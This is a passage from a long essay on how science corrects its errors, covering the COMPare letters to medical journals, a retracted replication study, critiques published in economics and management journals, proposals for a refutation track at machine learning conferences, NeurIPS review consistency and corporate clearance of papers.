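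Publication also doesn't guarantee attention. French complained that he had seen no press coverage of the 2023 result, although Bem's original claim had been reported around the world. Psychologists often overlook replications too. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, and fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited the replication. By Longino's standards, psychology had improved its venues for criticism much more than its uptake of criticism.

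### A retraction among the reformers

By the 2020s the critics of 2011 were influential, and their recommendations were being tested. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported on four laboratories that used large samples, preregistration (recording the plan publicly before the study) and open methods. Each laboratory contributed four new findings, and all four then tried to replicate all 16. The replications succeeded 86% of the time. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in November 2023.

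The authors included Nelson; Jonathan Schooler, who had refereed Bem's paper for *JPSP*; and Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. The 86% figure was very welcome to people who had spent a decade telling psychologists to work this way.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who study how science works, criticised a paper by others in their field in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. The researchers they criticised had stated in the paper that they preregistered their analyses. The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title. The project had originally set out largely to study the "decline effect", a supposed tendency for findings to shrink as researchers repeat them.

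The design also lacked a comparison group of laboratories using ordinary practices, so the study could not show that the recommended practices had caused the high success rate. The laboratories might have picked effects that were easy to reproduce.

The journal had the paper reviewed again, upheld the concerns and retracted it in September 2024, about ten months after publication. It also published the critique. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other charges, which included choosing outcomes after seeing the data. The editors invited them to submit a new version.

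Critics of the reformers therefore got a much better hearing than critics of Bem had in 2011, even though they were faulting some of the best-known people in their own field. The reformers themselves had given these critics an unusual advantage by making the project's plans public and dated, so anyone could compare the plans with the paper's claims. An editor who might have hesitated over a disagreement about methods could hardly ignore a false statement about a public document. Whether the study could support its conclusion at all was a matter of judgement, and the authors did not concede that point.

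The first round of peer review is less reassuring, because the reviewers passed a paper on the benefits of preregistration that misdescribed its own preregistration, although they could have checked the plans. They may have been less careful because they liked the conclusion, as some of Mahoney's referees may have been. But reviewers seldom compare any paper with its registered plan, and nobody sent these reviewers a version in which the recommended practices had failed, so we can't tell whether they would have checked it more carefully.

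## Critical letters and replications sent to the journal that published the original

When *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the reformers' paper, its editors had to accept that their review process had missed a false statement. Every journal that receives a critique of one of its articles has this problem. The editors who decide whether to publish the critique also chose the article's reviewers and accepted it, so a critique that is right about the article usually counts against them too.

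To test how five leading medical journals handle this conflict of interest, a group based mainly at Oxford sent them letters similar enough to compare.

### Fifty-eight letters about switched outcomes

A clinical trial usually measures many things, called outcomes. Before the trial starts, the researchers are supposed to record publicly which outcomes they will measure and which are primary, meaning the main test of the treatment. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes afterwards without telling the reader.

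Suppose a trial of a painkiller names pain after 12 weeks as its primary outcome and also measures nine other things, such as sleep and mobility. If the drug does nothing, the trial still has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in pain. But its chance of finding one in at least one of the ten outcomes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if the outcomes are independent. Outcomes in real trials are often correlated, which makes the risk smaller but still well above 5%. Researchers who find a difference only in sleep, and then write up the trial as a test of sleep, hide this much larger risk from the reader.

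Researchers can have good reasons to change a trial outcome. CONSORT, a trial-reporting guideline that 585 journals endorse, allows changes if the paper declares and explains them.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared every trial that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 with its protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, its registry entry. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

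The researchers sent a letter about each of the 58 trials to the journal that had published it. They wrote the letters from a template, kept to each journal's word limit and deadline, and did not comment on the authors' motives. Over the following year the journals published 23 of the letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with a primary outcome missing or demoted | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
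|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | none (online) |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 2 | 11 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 1 | 20 | 0 | – |

Whether a letter was published depended mostly on which journal received it. *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) each received 20 letters from the same people, based on the same template. *The Lancet* published 16 and *NEJM* published none. The seriousness of the errors doesn't explain the difference. Four of the letters to *The Lancet* were about missing or demoted primary outcomes, so at least 12 of those it published were about lesser discrepancies, as were nearly all the letters that *NEJM* rejected.

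The overall figure of 40% is less reliable than it looks, for the same reason. *NEJM* and *JAMA* each applied one general position to every letter, so the data are closer to a sample of five editorial policies than of 58 separate decisions. The 95% confidence interval of 27% to 53% is therefore too narrow as a guide to other journals. If each journal counts equally, the average publication rate is 56%. The 23 published letters include seven that first appeared as online comments, and only two of those later reached print. The researchers had planned to measure the share published in print, which is 18 of 58, or 31%.

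The study also had no comparison group. Goldacre and colleagues did not send letters on other subjects, so *NEJM* may have been just as unwilling to print uncritical letters that followed a template.

### The editors' reasons

*NEJM*'s editors wrote that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal was listed as an endorser. They said that they lacked the space to report every outcome, and that interested readers could compare an article with its protocol and registry entry themselves. Few readers would do so, since the comparison took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. The lack of space is also a weak excuse, because *NEJM*'s trial reports included an average of 2.9 unplanned outcomes each.

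*JAMA*'s editors objected that the letters were vague and repetitive. This was a fair complaint, since the letters gave numbers without naming the outcomes and all ended with the same two paragraphs, although each linked to the full data. The researchers removed the repetition and named every misreported outcome in later letters, but the editors published none of these either and stopped replying. The editors had also said that they would not ordinarily consider letters that simply pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes or discrepancies with a registry. That rule would have excluded most of the letters, however well written.

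The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all five letters online but added under four of them that the comments did not merit a response. They also published an 850-word critique of the project. It argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agreed that outcomes can change and objected only to undeclared changes, but the journal declined to print their answer. After the editors' comment, no trial author discussed whether the outcomes were correct. The editors later said that they had not meant to discourage replies.

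They also said they trusted protocols more than registries, which they thought were often out of date. But none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One article promised its protocol on request, but when the researchers asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences told them it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the article's statement about data sharing. It also began to require protocols to publish alongside all future trials, a change it said it had already planned.

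The editors and the researchers disagreed about facts as well as policy. *NEJM* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the editors were wrong on all six points, and on one had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The researchers admitted two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had identified. They were judging a dispute to which they were a party, and two of them had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign. However, they had put all their coding online, where the editors and trial authors they had criticized had a strong motive to look for mistakes.

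Only one of the 58 misreported trials received a formal correction about its outcomes, in the *BMJ*. That journal did not correct another trial that Goldacre and colleagues said had similar problems.

### Limits on criticism at other journals

Medical journals are unusually open to criticism, at least in their stated policies. All 15 of the clinical medicine journals that Hardwicke and colleagues checked accepted post-publication critiques, compared with 63% of journals overall and two of 15 in mathematics. Of the 123 journals that did not accept them, 83 were members of COPE, whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication, either on their own site or on an external moderated one.

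Among journals that set numerical limits on critiques, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after the article appeared. In clinical medicine they were 400 words and four weeks. *NEJM* gave letter writers 175 words and three weeks, and *The Lancet* 250 words and two weeks. A critic can report a missing outcome in 175 words but can't explain a new analysis of the data. A deadline of two or three weeks also rules out most criticism that depends on repeating the work.

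Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018 in journals that accepted critiques. Only 39 of the articles (1.9%) were linked to a critique. The journals may have been refusing critiques or rarely receiving any. Strict limits on critiques are probably not the main cause, because clinical medicine had the strictest limits but also the highest share of articles with a critique (13%).

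Those 39 articles had received 58 critiques, and the journals published corrections in response to only two of them. Half of the critiques were behind a paywall, including seven about articles that were free to read. Similarly, when Goldacre's group wrote to *Annals*, anyone could read a trial's abstract but only registered users could read the comments.

### King's replication of a study on sustainability

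Andrew King, a business school professor at Boston University, spent more than two years trying to correct a 2014 article in *Management Science* by Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim. The article, which has more than 6,000 citations, reported that companies with strong sustainability policies had higher stock returns and better accounting results than similar companies without them. In *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, King (2024) concluded that the article's evidence was too weak to support these claims.

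King criticised the article for labelling an important result as statistically significant when it was not. He also questioned how the researchers had chosen the companies to compare. They reported using strict criteria to match 98% of the "high sustainability" companies with very similar "low sustainability" ones. When King applied the published criteria, he could match fewer than 15%. He argued that the pairs must have been either too few to analyse or too different to compare.

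King's second alternative may be too strong. Looser matching weakens a comparison but doesn't always make it worthless, because researchers can adjust for some of the remaining differences. Still, readers can't judge how reliable the comparison is if the article describes a method the authors didn't use.

King first wrote to the three authors in September 2023. By his account, they did not answer that email or more than half a dozen later ones. He asked colleagues to encourage them to reply, but few would help, and one well-known professor told him, "I'm too much of a coward."

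He then submitted a comment to *Management Science*, which rejected it. King writes in Trellis' *A landmark sustainability study was wrong. Correcting it took two years* that the reviewers objected to his tone and thought authors should have "discretion" in how they work. One was inclined not to review a revised version unless it came with a note from the original authors. This condition would let criticised authors block a comment by not replying. Under COPE's procedure, the journal publishes a sound critique even if the authors don't reply.

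King appealed twice, without success. Meanwhile the authors had admitted to the editor that the result was not significant, and said they had left out the word "not" by a typing error. According to King, the journal still refused his request for a correction. He then described the error on LinkedIn, and within days he heard that a correction was on its way. The journal told him that the authors had sent it before his post and that somebody had mislaid it. *Management Science*, under a new editor, published the one-page notice as *Erratum to "The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance"* (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, 2025).

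King had more success at the *Journal of Management Scientific Reports*, which was founded in 2022 and welcomes replications. It published his study in its May 2025 issue (*JoMSR Volume 3, Issue 2 now published*, 2025). King praised its reviewers as thorough and tough. Their approval makes it less likely that the criticism *Management Science* rejected was worthless, although the comment he sent there may have been weaker than the article he published after receiving their advice.

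In July and August 2025 King complained to Harvard Business School, where Serafeim works, and London Business School, where Ioannou works. He alleged that the authors could not have used the method they described. Soon afterwards the authors acknowledged misreporting it. They said the description belonged to an exploratory study they had cut to save space, and that they had left those sentences in by mistake. King replied that the sentences were already in the earliest available draft, and that no available draft contained the exploratory study.

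Harvard would not tell King whether it was taking any action. London Business School found no intentional falsehood by Ioannou, who had not had access to the raw data or run the analysis. The school said the problem was minor and did not affect the findings, and it planned to address what it considered "poor practice" with training or something similar. Eccles had moved to Oxford, which told King that Harvard was responsible because the research had taken place there.

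London Business School may have been right about Ioannou. Universities investigate misconduct, which often depends on what a person knew and intended. But readers need to know whether the article's description is true, and the authors had already admitted that it was not. Only the journal could publish that alongside the article, but its policy allowed only authors to request a correction, and they did not.

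The dispute has since continued in print. *JOMSR volume 4 issue 1 now published* (Martin, 2026) lists a commentary by Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim on the replication and a response by King. *Management Science* has also let King submit a new comment, after deciding that the authors had not been responsive.

Nearly all the details of the private exchanges come from King, who was angry when he told the story in January 2026. The reviewers may have had better objections than the ones he quotes. The mislabelled result is better evidence than the rest, because the authors conceded the error and the erratum confirms that King was right about it. By his account, the journal first refused to correct the error even though the authors had admitted it. Carelessness could explain part of the delay, if somebody really did mislay the correction, but it doesn't explain the refusal.

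### Comments in the *American Economic Review*

In economics, the evidence goes beyond a single critic's account because leading journals have published formal comments on their own articles for decades. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examines all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2020. The original authors replied to 37 of them.

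The *AER* sends each comment to the author it criticises and to other referees, and doesn't automatically give that author the right to publish a reply. This is more balanced than the arrangement King encountered, because the criticised author must give the editor reasons and other people also review the comment.

Comments made up more than 10% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* in the 1980s and into the 1990s, but the share has since fallen to 2% or 3%. In a short survey, all the journal's editors since 1985 agreed that its policy on comments had not explicitly changed. Several thought that economists had less reason to write them. Orley Ashenfelter said that comments count for less than other publications in tenure decisions and are tedious to referee. Robert Moffitt suspected that many critics would rather write a new paper than spend months arguing with the original authors.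 Pinelopi Goldberg suggested that longer and more rigorous articles might leave fewer questions open.

The explanations that don't blame editors are plausible, though editors have an interest in them. The causes they describe would reduce the number of comments even at a journal that welcomed criticism. Without counts of submitted and rejected comments, nobody can say how much of the decline is due to authors and how much to the journal.

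Critics also tend to have less standing than the people they criticise. On average, commenters had held their doctorates for nine years and published 1.4 papers in the top five economics journals, while the original authors had held theirs for 15 years and published 6.0. A young economist may therefore be criticising someone who will later referee their papers or be asked about their promotion. Longino's condition of equal intellectual authority is hard to meet when the difference is this large.

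Comments had little visible effect even after the *AER* printed them. Other researchers cited the comments about seven times a year on average, compared with 74 times a year for the original papers over the same period. Original authors also rarely mentioned the criticism. Of the 190 papers in which they cited their own criticised work after the comments appeared, only 22 also cited the comment.

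For 46 of the 56 comments, the original paper received more citations per year after the comment than before it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues concluded that economics does not correct itself. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people ignore comments, because an effective criticism can slow the growth in a paper's citations without stopping it. Among 40 papers with enough data, the upward trend in citations flattened or reversed significantly for 23, and citations declined significantly for five. But a paper's citations usually stop rising at some point anyway, and the most cited of the criticised papers followed much the same pattern as other articles from the same issues.

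Some comments confirmed the original or criticised only part of it, so not every comment should have reduced the original's influence. The researchers read all the exchanges and asked the authors on both sides whether anyone who cites the original should also cite the comment. The original authors were far less likely than the critics to think so. The researchers' own ratings were closer to the critics', and comments the researchers thought people should always cite were often ignored too.

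Comments are only one form of criticism. In a review of leading economics journals, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer looked more widely for "policing replications", studies that check other economists' work in the spirit of Merton's organised scepticism, and found that these were rare as well. Economists did not punish them for such findings. *Economic Inquiry* published the study of *AER* comments in 2025 and gave it a prize, according to the journal's *2025 Best EI Article Award Announced*. The study criticised economists in general and their treatment of comments in another journal, so *Economic Inquiry* did not have to correct anything it had published.

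### Are the letters worth printing?

Editors who refuse critiques often call them weak, repetitive or too late to matter. Each of these complaints is partly true.

Many critiques are minor. Of the 58 that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 51 contained no new data or analysis, even though these were critiques that journals had chosen to print. Goldacre's group sent letters that were accurate by its own account, but 45 of the 58 letters concerned trials that had correctly reported all their planned primary outcomes. An editor could reasonably think that a missing secondary outcome seldom changes what a doctor should do. But editors at *Annals* and *NEJM* defended the reporting as well as calling the errors minor. A journal that publicly endorses a guideline should be willing to tell readers when it does not follow it.

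A critique can also lack new analysis because the critic has no data. In Hardwicke's sample, only eight of the 58 critiques addressed articles that said their data were available, and in five of those cases the critic had to ask the authors for the data. The *AER* has required authors to share data since 2005, and since 2018 it has had a data editor who checks that the code reproduces each accepted paper's results. These policies make substantial criticism easier to write and may prevent some of the errors that critics would otherwise have to point out, although the editor's checks are unlikely to find deeper mistakes in the code.

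The 11 letters were nearly identical because the trials had the same kind of fault. Repetition is a good reason not to print them all, but a doctor who reads one of the trials needs to know about its fault. *JAMA* could have linked a short online note to each article without using space in print. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted their letters on the day they received them.

The argument about lateness is stronger for news than for research. King first wrote to the authors nine years after their article appeared, and by his count people were still citing it about 2,000 times a year in 2026. A correction would have mattered far more to readers then than in the first few weeks. Journals are also inconsistent about time. *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks to write, then took five months, on average, to publish their letters.

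A careful editor may need several referees and months of correspondence to settle a dispute that few people follow. Editors could also use the citation figures from economics to argue that critiques aren't worth this work because nobody reads them. But critiques are easy to miss partly because journals print them separately, sometimes behind a paywall and often long after the original. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every reader of the article saw a prominent notice.

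Even if all these objections were right, they would not explain why the editors who published an article should be the ones to apply them. With a registered report, a journal commits to a study before anyone knows whom the results will embarrass, but editors who receive a letter about a published article already know its target. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that journals hire an independent editor to handle critiques, and that they report how many critiques they receive, reject and publish. Goldacre and colleagues propose that journals post online all correspondence that meets a basic standard. They are more cautious about an outside body to hear appeals, because it might be slow and interest groups could abuse it.

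Critics can also post comments on a website independent of the journals. The US-based PubMed Commons offered this for medical research but closed in 2018 because too few people used it.

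## Refutations and replications at machine learning conferences

The big machine learning conferences have no editorial board that could reconsider a refusal to correct a paper, as a journal editor can. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that these conferences therefore have no proper way to correct what they publish. Nobody can make authors withdraw a flawed paper, and authors rarely withdraw one voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) lets the public comment on submissions online, but few people see the comments and no independent expert checks them.

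They doubt that better reviewing would solve this. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and submissions have grown much faster than the number of people qualified to review them. They instead propose a separate track, with its own review criteria, for papers that criticise earlier ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the main tracks of these conferences accept some critical papers, but they argue that such papers have a harder time in review, usually for reasons other than hostility. In many cases, they write, reviewers are indifferent to the criticised work and so see little value in a paper about its faults. Less often, a reviewer has ties to the criticised work, such as a job at the AI developer behind it.

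### Two of their examples

In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave an Outstanding Paper Award to *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022). The paper was about dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one. Researchers had developed condensation to make training more efficient, and Dong and colleagues claimed that it also protects the privacy of the original data.

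They supported the claim with a proof and experiments. The proof puts a limit, proportional to m/n, on how much any one real record can affect the trained model. Here n is the number of real records and m the number of artificial ones, so condensing 50,000 photographs into 500 gives a ratio of 0.01. The experiments used membership inference attacks, which try to determine from a trained model whether a particular record was in its training data.

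Three months later, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) disputed both parts in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*. They found no statistically significant evidence that condensation protected privacy better than a naive baseline. Earlier results also showed that the standard method, which adds random noise during training, was more accurate and had a provably lower rate of successful attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one of the proof's assumptions is stronger than its conclusion. Such a proof can be valid but useless, because establishing the assumption would already establish the conclusion.

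The error matters because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, privacy failures are hard to detect until somebody attacks the system. The case is good evidence for the complaint about correction, since a reader who finds only the award paper would not learn of the dispute. It is not evidence about reviewers, because Schaeffer and colleagues cite the critique as a preprint and do not say that any conference rejected it.

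An example from neuroscience even counts against them, because NeurIPS published a critique of work it had recently honoured. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. A 2018 paper in *Nature* and two papers that NeurIPS had singled out as Spotlights reported that similar patterns emerge naturally in artificial networks trained to track their own position. In the 2022 NeurIPS proceedings, Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete found that the researchers had subtly built the patterns into the networks, and that the task did not produce them.

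### The demand for novelty

NeurIPS reviewers judge originality and significance as well as technical quality. The originality and significance criteria can count against a critique even when reviewers have no ill will toward it. Readers can use a new method, but a paper showing that a method doesn't work may only give them a reason not to use it, which is of little value to a reviewer who never intended to use the method.

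In a blog post, Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, quotes reviews of his group's papers on the limits of neural networks. By his account, editors objected that the papers offered no solution but did not dispute the findings. One ICML reviewer complained that the authors gave no "methods or suggestions to overcome their proposed problem" and declined to raise the paper's rating. Reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and a biology journal made similar complaints.

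Bowers argues that these reviewers misunderstand falsification. To refute a claim about a particular model, a critic only has to show that this model fails, not build a better one or rule out every future model. That is correct, but a conference also has to decide which correct papers to accept. The ICML editor said that acceptance did not require a solution, but complained that much of the paper reproduced known failures. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that typical NeurIPS papers often point to "a fundamental failure mode", so this reviewer apparently accepted criticism as a contribution but wanted it to be more far-reaching.

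A demand for novelty, like *JPSP*'s ban on replications, keeps out work that confirms earlier results. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that do worse than expected. They think conferences publish the second kind of result more often, though they base this on impression and not a count. If they are right, a critique has a better chance of being published than an ordinary null result.

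Critics who expect indifference may also never write a paper, and even a complete audit of submissions would miss their criticism. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Keller Jordan found that the developers of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. Jordan reported this only on Twitter because he had concluded that other researchers would not value a publication about it.

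Area chairs can't easily solve the problem by choosing other reviewers, because the people who care most whether a method fails are often those who invented it or built on it.

NeurIPS's written criteria are more favourable to critics than the reviews Bowers received suggest. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method and that insights from evaluating existing methods are "equally valuable". Authors who choose the "Negative Results" type do not have to offer a remedy, which removes the main objection Bowers met. But the result must contradict a popular belief and change how the community approaches an important question. One of NeurIPS's model papers for this type, from 2016, argued that the usual explanations of why neural networks perform well on new data could not be right. Showing that a single award-winning paper is wrong would seldom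 meet that standard, especially if experts already doubted it.

### Anecdotes and award-winning critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims rest on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about critiques in machine learning. They also have a stake in the question, since three of the five disputes they describe at most length involve critiques by members of their own team. In another anecdote, Schaeffer publicly accused another team of deliberately leaving contradictory evidence out of an ICLR 2025 submission. The area chair rejected the submission, but others overruled the area chair and the paper became a Spotlight. This is Schaeffer's account, and the people who overruled the area chair may have had good reasons.

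Machine learning conferences do sometimes reward prominent criticism of their own field. In 2021 NeurIPS gave an award to a paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues that re-examined more than 16 well-known publications in deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. They concluded that many algorithms were not the improvements their developers had claimed. The paper criticised a whole subfield but also offered better statistical tools for comparing algorithms. Like "False-Positive Psychology" ten years earlier, it was new as well as critical, so its success fits the idea that reviewers care more about novelty than about protecting the field.

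Conferences have also published more recent critiques. In 2025, ICLR's blog post track published a reassessment of a paper that had won an award at another conference the year before. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which criticizes NeurIPS itself, and included it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. This was a fairly generous response to criticism, although the paper proposes a reform and doesn't threaten any particular researcher's results.

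These accepted critiques show that conferences do not refuse all criticism, but they don't establish that a critique has the same chance of acceptance as an equally good paper of another kind, because the famous papers are the ones that were accepted. Counting rejected critiques would help only if one also knew how often conferences reject good papers arbitrarily.

### When two committees judge the same paper

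NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its review decisions are. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
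|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Papers with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| One committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.6% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on 74% and 77% of papers, whereas two committees deciding at random would agree on about 64% at NeurIPS's usual acceptance rate. Much of that agreement was about which papers to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

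So even if nobody minded the criticism, a new committee would reject a critique as good as the average accepted paper about half the time. If all accepted papers were equally strong, two new committees would both reject the same paper about a quarter of the time. Because some accepted papers are weaker than others, double rejections are somewhat more common than that.

One rejection is very weak evidence of bias. Suppose that bias would cut a good critique's chance of acceptance from 50% to 25%. A biased conference would then reject it 75% of the time, and an unbiased one 50% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the conference was biased should raise that to only 60% after one rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a bias, researchers would need the decisions on about 58 critical papers and 58 uncritical papers of the same quality.

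The randomness does not seem to have changed much since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public ICLR review scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. Huang's method is less reliable than an experiment, and it underestimated the disagreement in the main test against the 2021 results.

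Cortes and Lawrence attribute the inconsistency mostly to differences of opinion. After they adjusted for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores reflected views that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Scores correlated significantly with citations over the next seven years for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, so reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. A middling score for a sound critique is therefore weak evidence of how useful other researchers would find it.

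But these experiments can't detect a bias that both committees share. If both reject a critique because it offers no new method, that counts as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions need not be correct, and suggest that some variation may keep a type of paper from being rejected everywhere. Because this randomness makes a single rejection uninformative, critics have a reason to resubmit. A series of rejections for the same reason, like those Bowers quotes, is harder to attribute to chance, though he chose which reviews to quote. If the pattern is real, it suggests a shared standard among reviewers more than hostility.

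### The proposed track and the objections to it

Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers in the new track to apply a different standard. A critique would have to be correct, give evidence that reviewers can check, and address the central claims, methods or assumptions of the earlier work. It would also have to be constructive, meaning that it improves the record and discusses the research instead of the people. Reviewers would judge its significance by how influential the criticised work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding, and they would not require a new method. The conference would link each accepted critique to its target and invite the criticised authors to take part in the review.

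Advocates of a conference track for critiques model it on the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, after deciding that its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on either. They want a prestigious conference to host the new track because critiques published elsewhere attract little attention. For example, one critique in the online journal *Distill* has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

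The criteria would remove the demand for novelty, but a reviewer who doesn't care about the criticised work can still call it too minor to be worth refuting. The critic Andreas Kirsch chose *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but he still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted his paper.

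The criteria might also exclude some of the criticism that Schaeffer and colleagues care about. They want the track to reject papers that only point out errors of attribution. Yet one of their leading examples is a blog post by their co-author Francesco Orabona, who argued that the main contribution of an ICML 2023 award paper was eight years old. Orabona also claimed that earlier work contained stronger results, but a strict reviewer might still call the post a dispute about credit.

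Schaeffer and colleagues consider the objection that important critiques already get into the main tracks, as Agarwal's did. They reply that a few celebrated papers don't give the field the regular discussion of errors it needs. They also consider the worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and rely on the criteria and on replies from the criticised authors to prevent this. However, giving those authors a role in the review is risky. Bem's review helped to delay a sound replication of his own work. The risk would depend largely on whether the criticised authors could influence the decision or only comment on it.

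The third objection is that refutations can be wrong. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Jie Zhang and colleagues wrote a refutation which at first claimed that the defence was not robust, but they later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. The team included Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written the critique of the privacy paper, so even very experienced critics can get a refutation wrong.

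Zhang's group could correct its preprint. If a conference had published the first version, the group would have faced the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues complain about. A track for refutations therefore needs a procedure for corrections at least as much as the main track does, because an error in a refutation can discredit someone else's sound work. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers, which might catch some errors before publication but would be hard to fit into a conference timetable.

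### The 2026 reproducibility track

NeurIPS has not adopted this proposal, but it announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge would become an official track of its 2026 conference. Since 2018, the challenge has invited researchers to repeat published work and report what they find. In the announcement, NeurIPS concedes that the community's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, and promises to value failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations.

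Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a paper before the organisers give it a light review, mainly to check that it fits the track. The organisers accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December 2026, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). That is few compared with the thousands of papers in the 2025 main track, or the 64 other TMLR papers in NeurIPS's 2026 Journal Track. The track's acceptance rate would be little guide to how reviewers treat replications, because TMLR had already done the main selection.

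The list suggests that novelty mattered less than usual. It includes two studies of one technique for interpreting neural networks and two of one fairness method. The conference gave its Best Paper Award to an audit of its own recent papers, from NeurIPS 2025.

One of the two Outstanding Paper Awards went to Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch, who had written their paper to show what a submission to the proposed track might look like. It examines an ICLR 2025 paper on min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word, and concludes that the evidence does not support that paper's main claim. Kirsch was one of the authors they criticised, and they had cited Kirsch's own difficulties in publishing a critique in support of the track.

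Their success shows that at least one combative critique could reach NeurIPS by this route, but the track is narrower than the one they proposed. Submissions must focus on reproducibility, replicability or whether results generalise, so a critic who accepts a paper's results but thinks its assumptions unrealistic might not qualify. The call includes no special role for the criticised authors and no commitment to link a replication to the original paper. The papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS, and their authors present them only in Sydney, although the conference also meets in Atlanta and Paris.

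The call also covers only work published since 2025. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude a new critique of the 2022 privacy paper, and it would have excluded Agarwal's study of publications up to six years old. Critics of older work still have to persuade main-track reviewers that they have found something new.

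## Company clearance of papers about the company's own products

Anyone can submit a critique to NeurIPS or a journal, but a researcher at an AI company may first need the company's permission. Google's clearance process is the best documented, because staff have leaked many emails about it. In 2020, Google researchers had to put drafts through a system called PubApprove before sending them to a journal or conference. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that this took two weeks. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces his email in full.

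Google's standard review checked papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, the company added another review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting on certain subjects. Reuters revealed this procedure that December in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Lawyers look for sentences that could hurt the company in court, and public relations staff look for sentences that could embarrass it, but neither group has to judge whether the findings are true.

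After a journal rejects a paper, the author can submit it to another, but a company's refusal to clear an employee's paper applies to every journal and conference.

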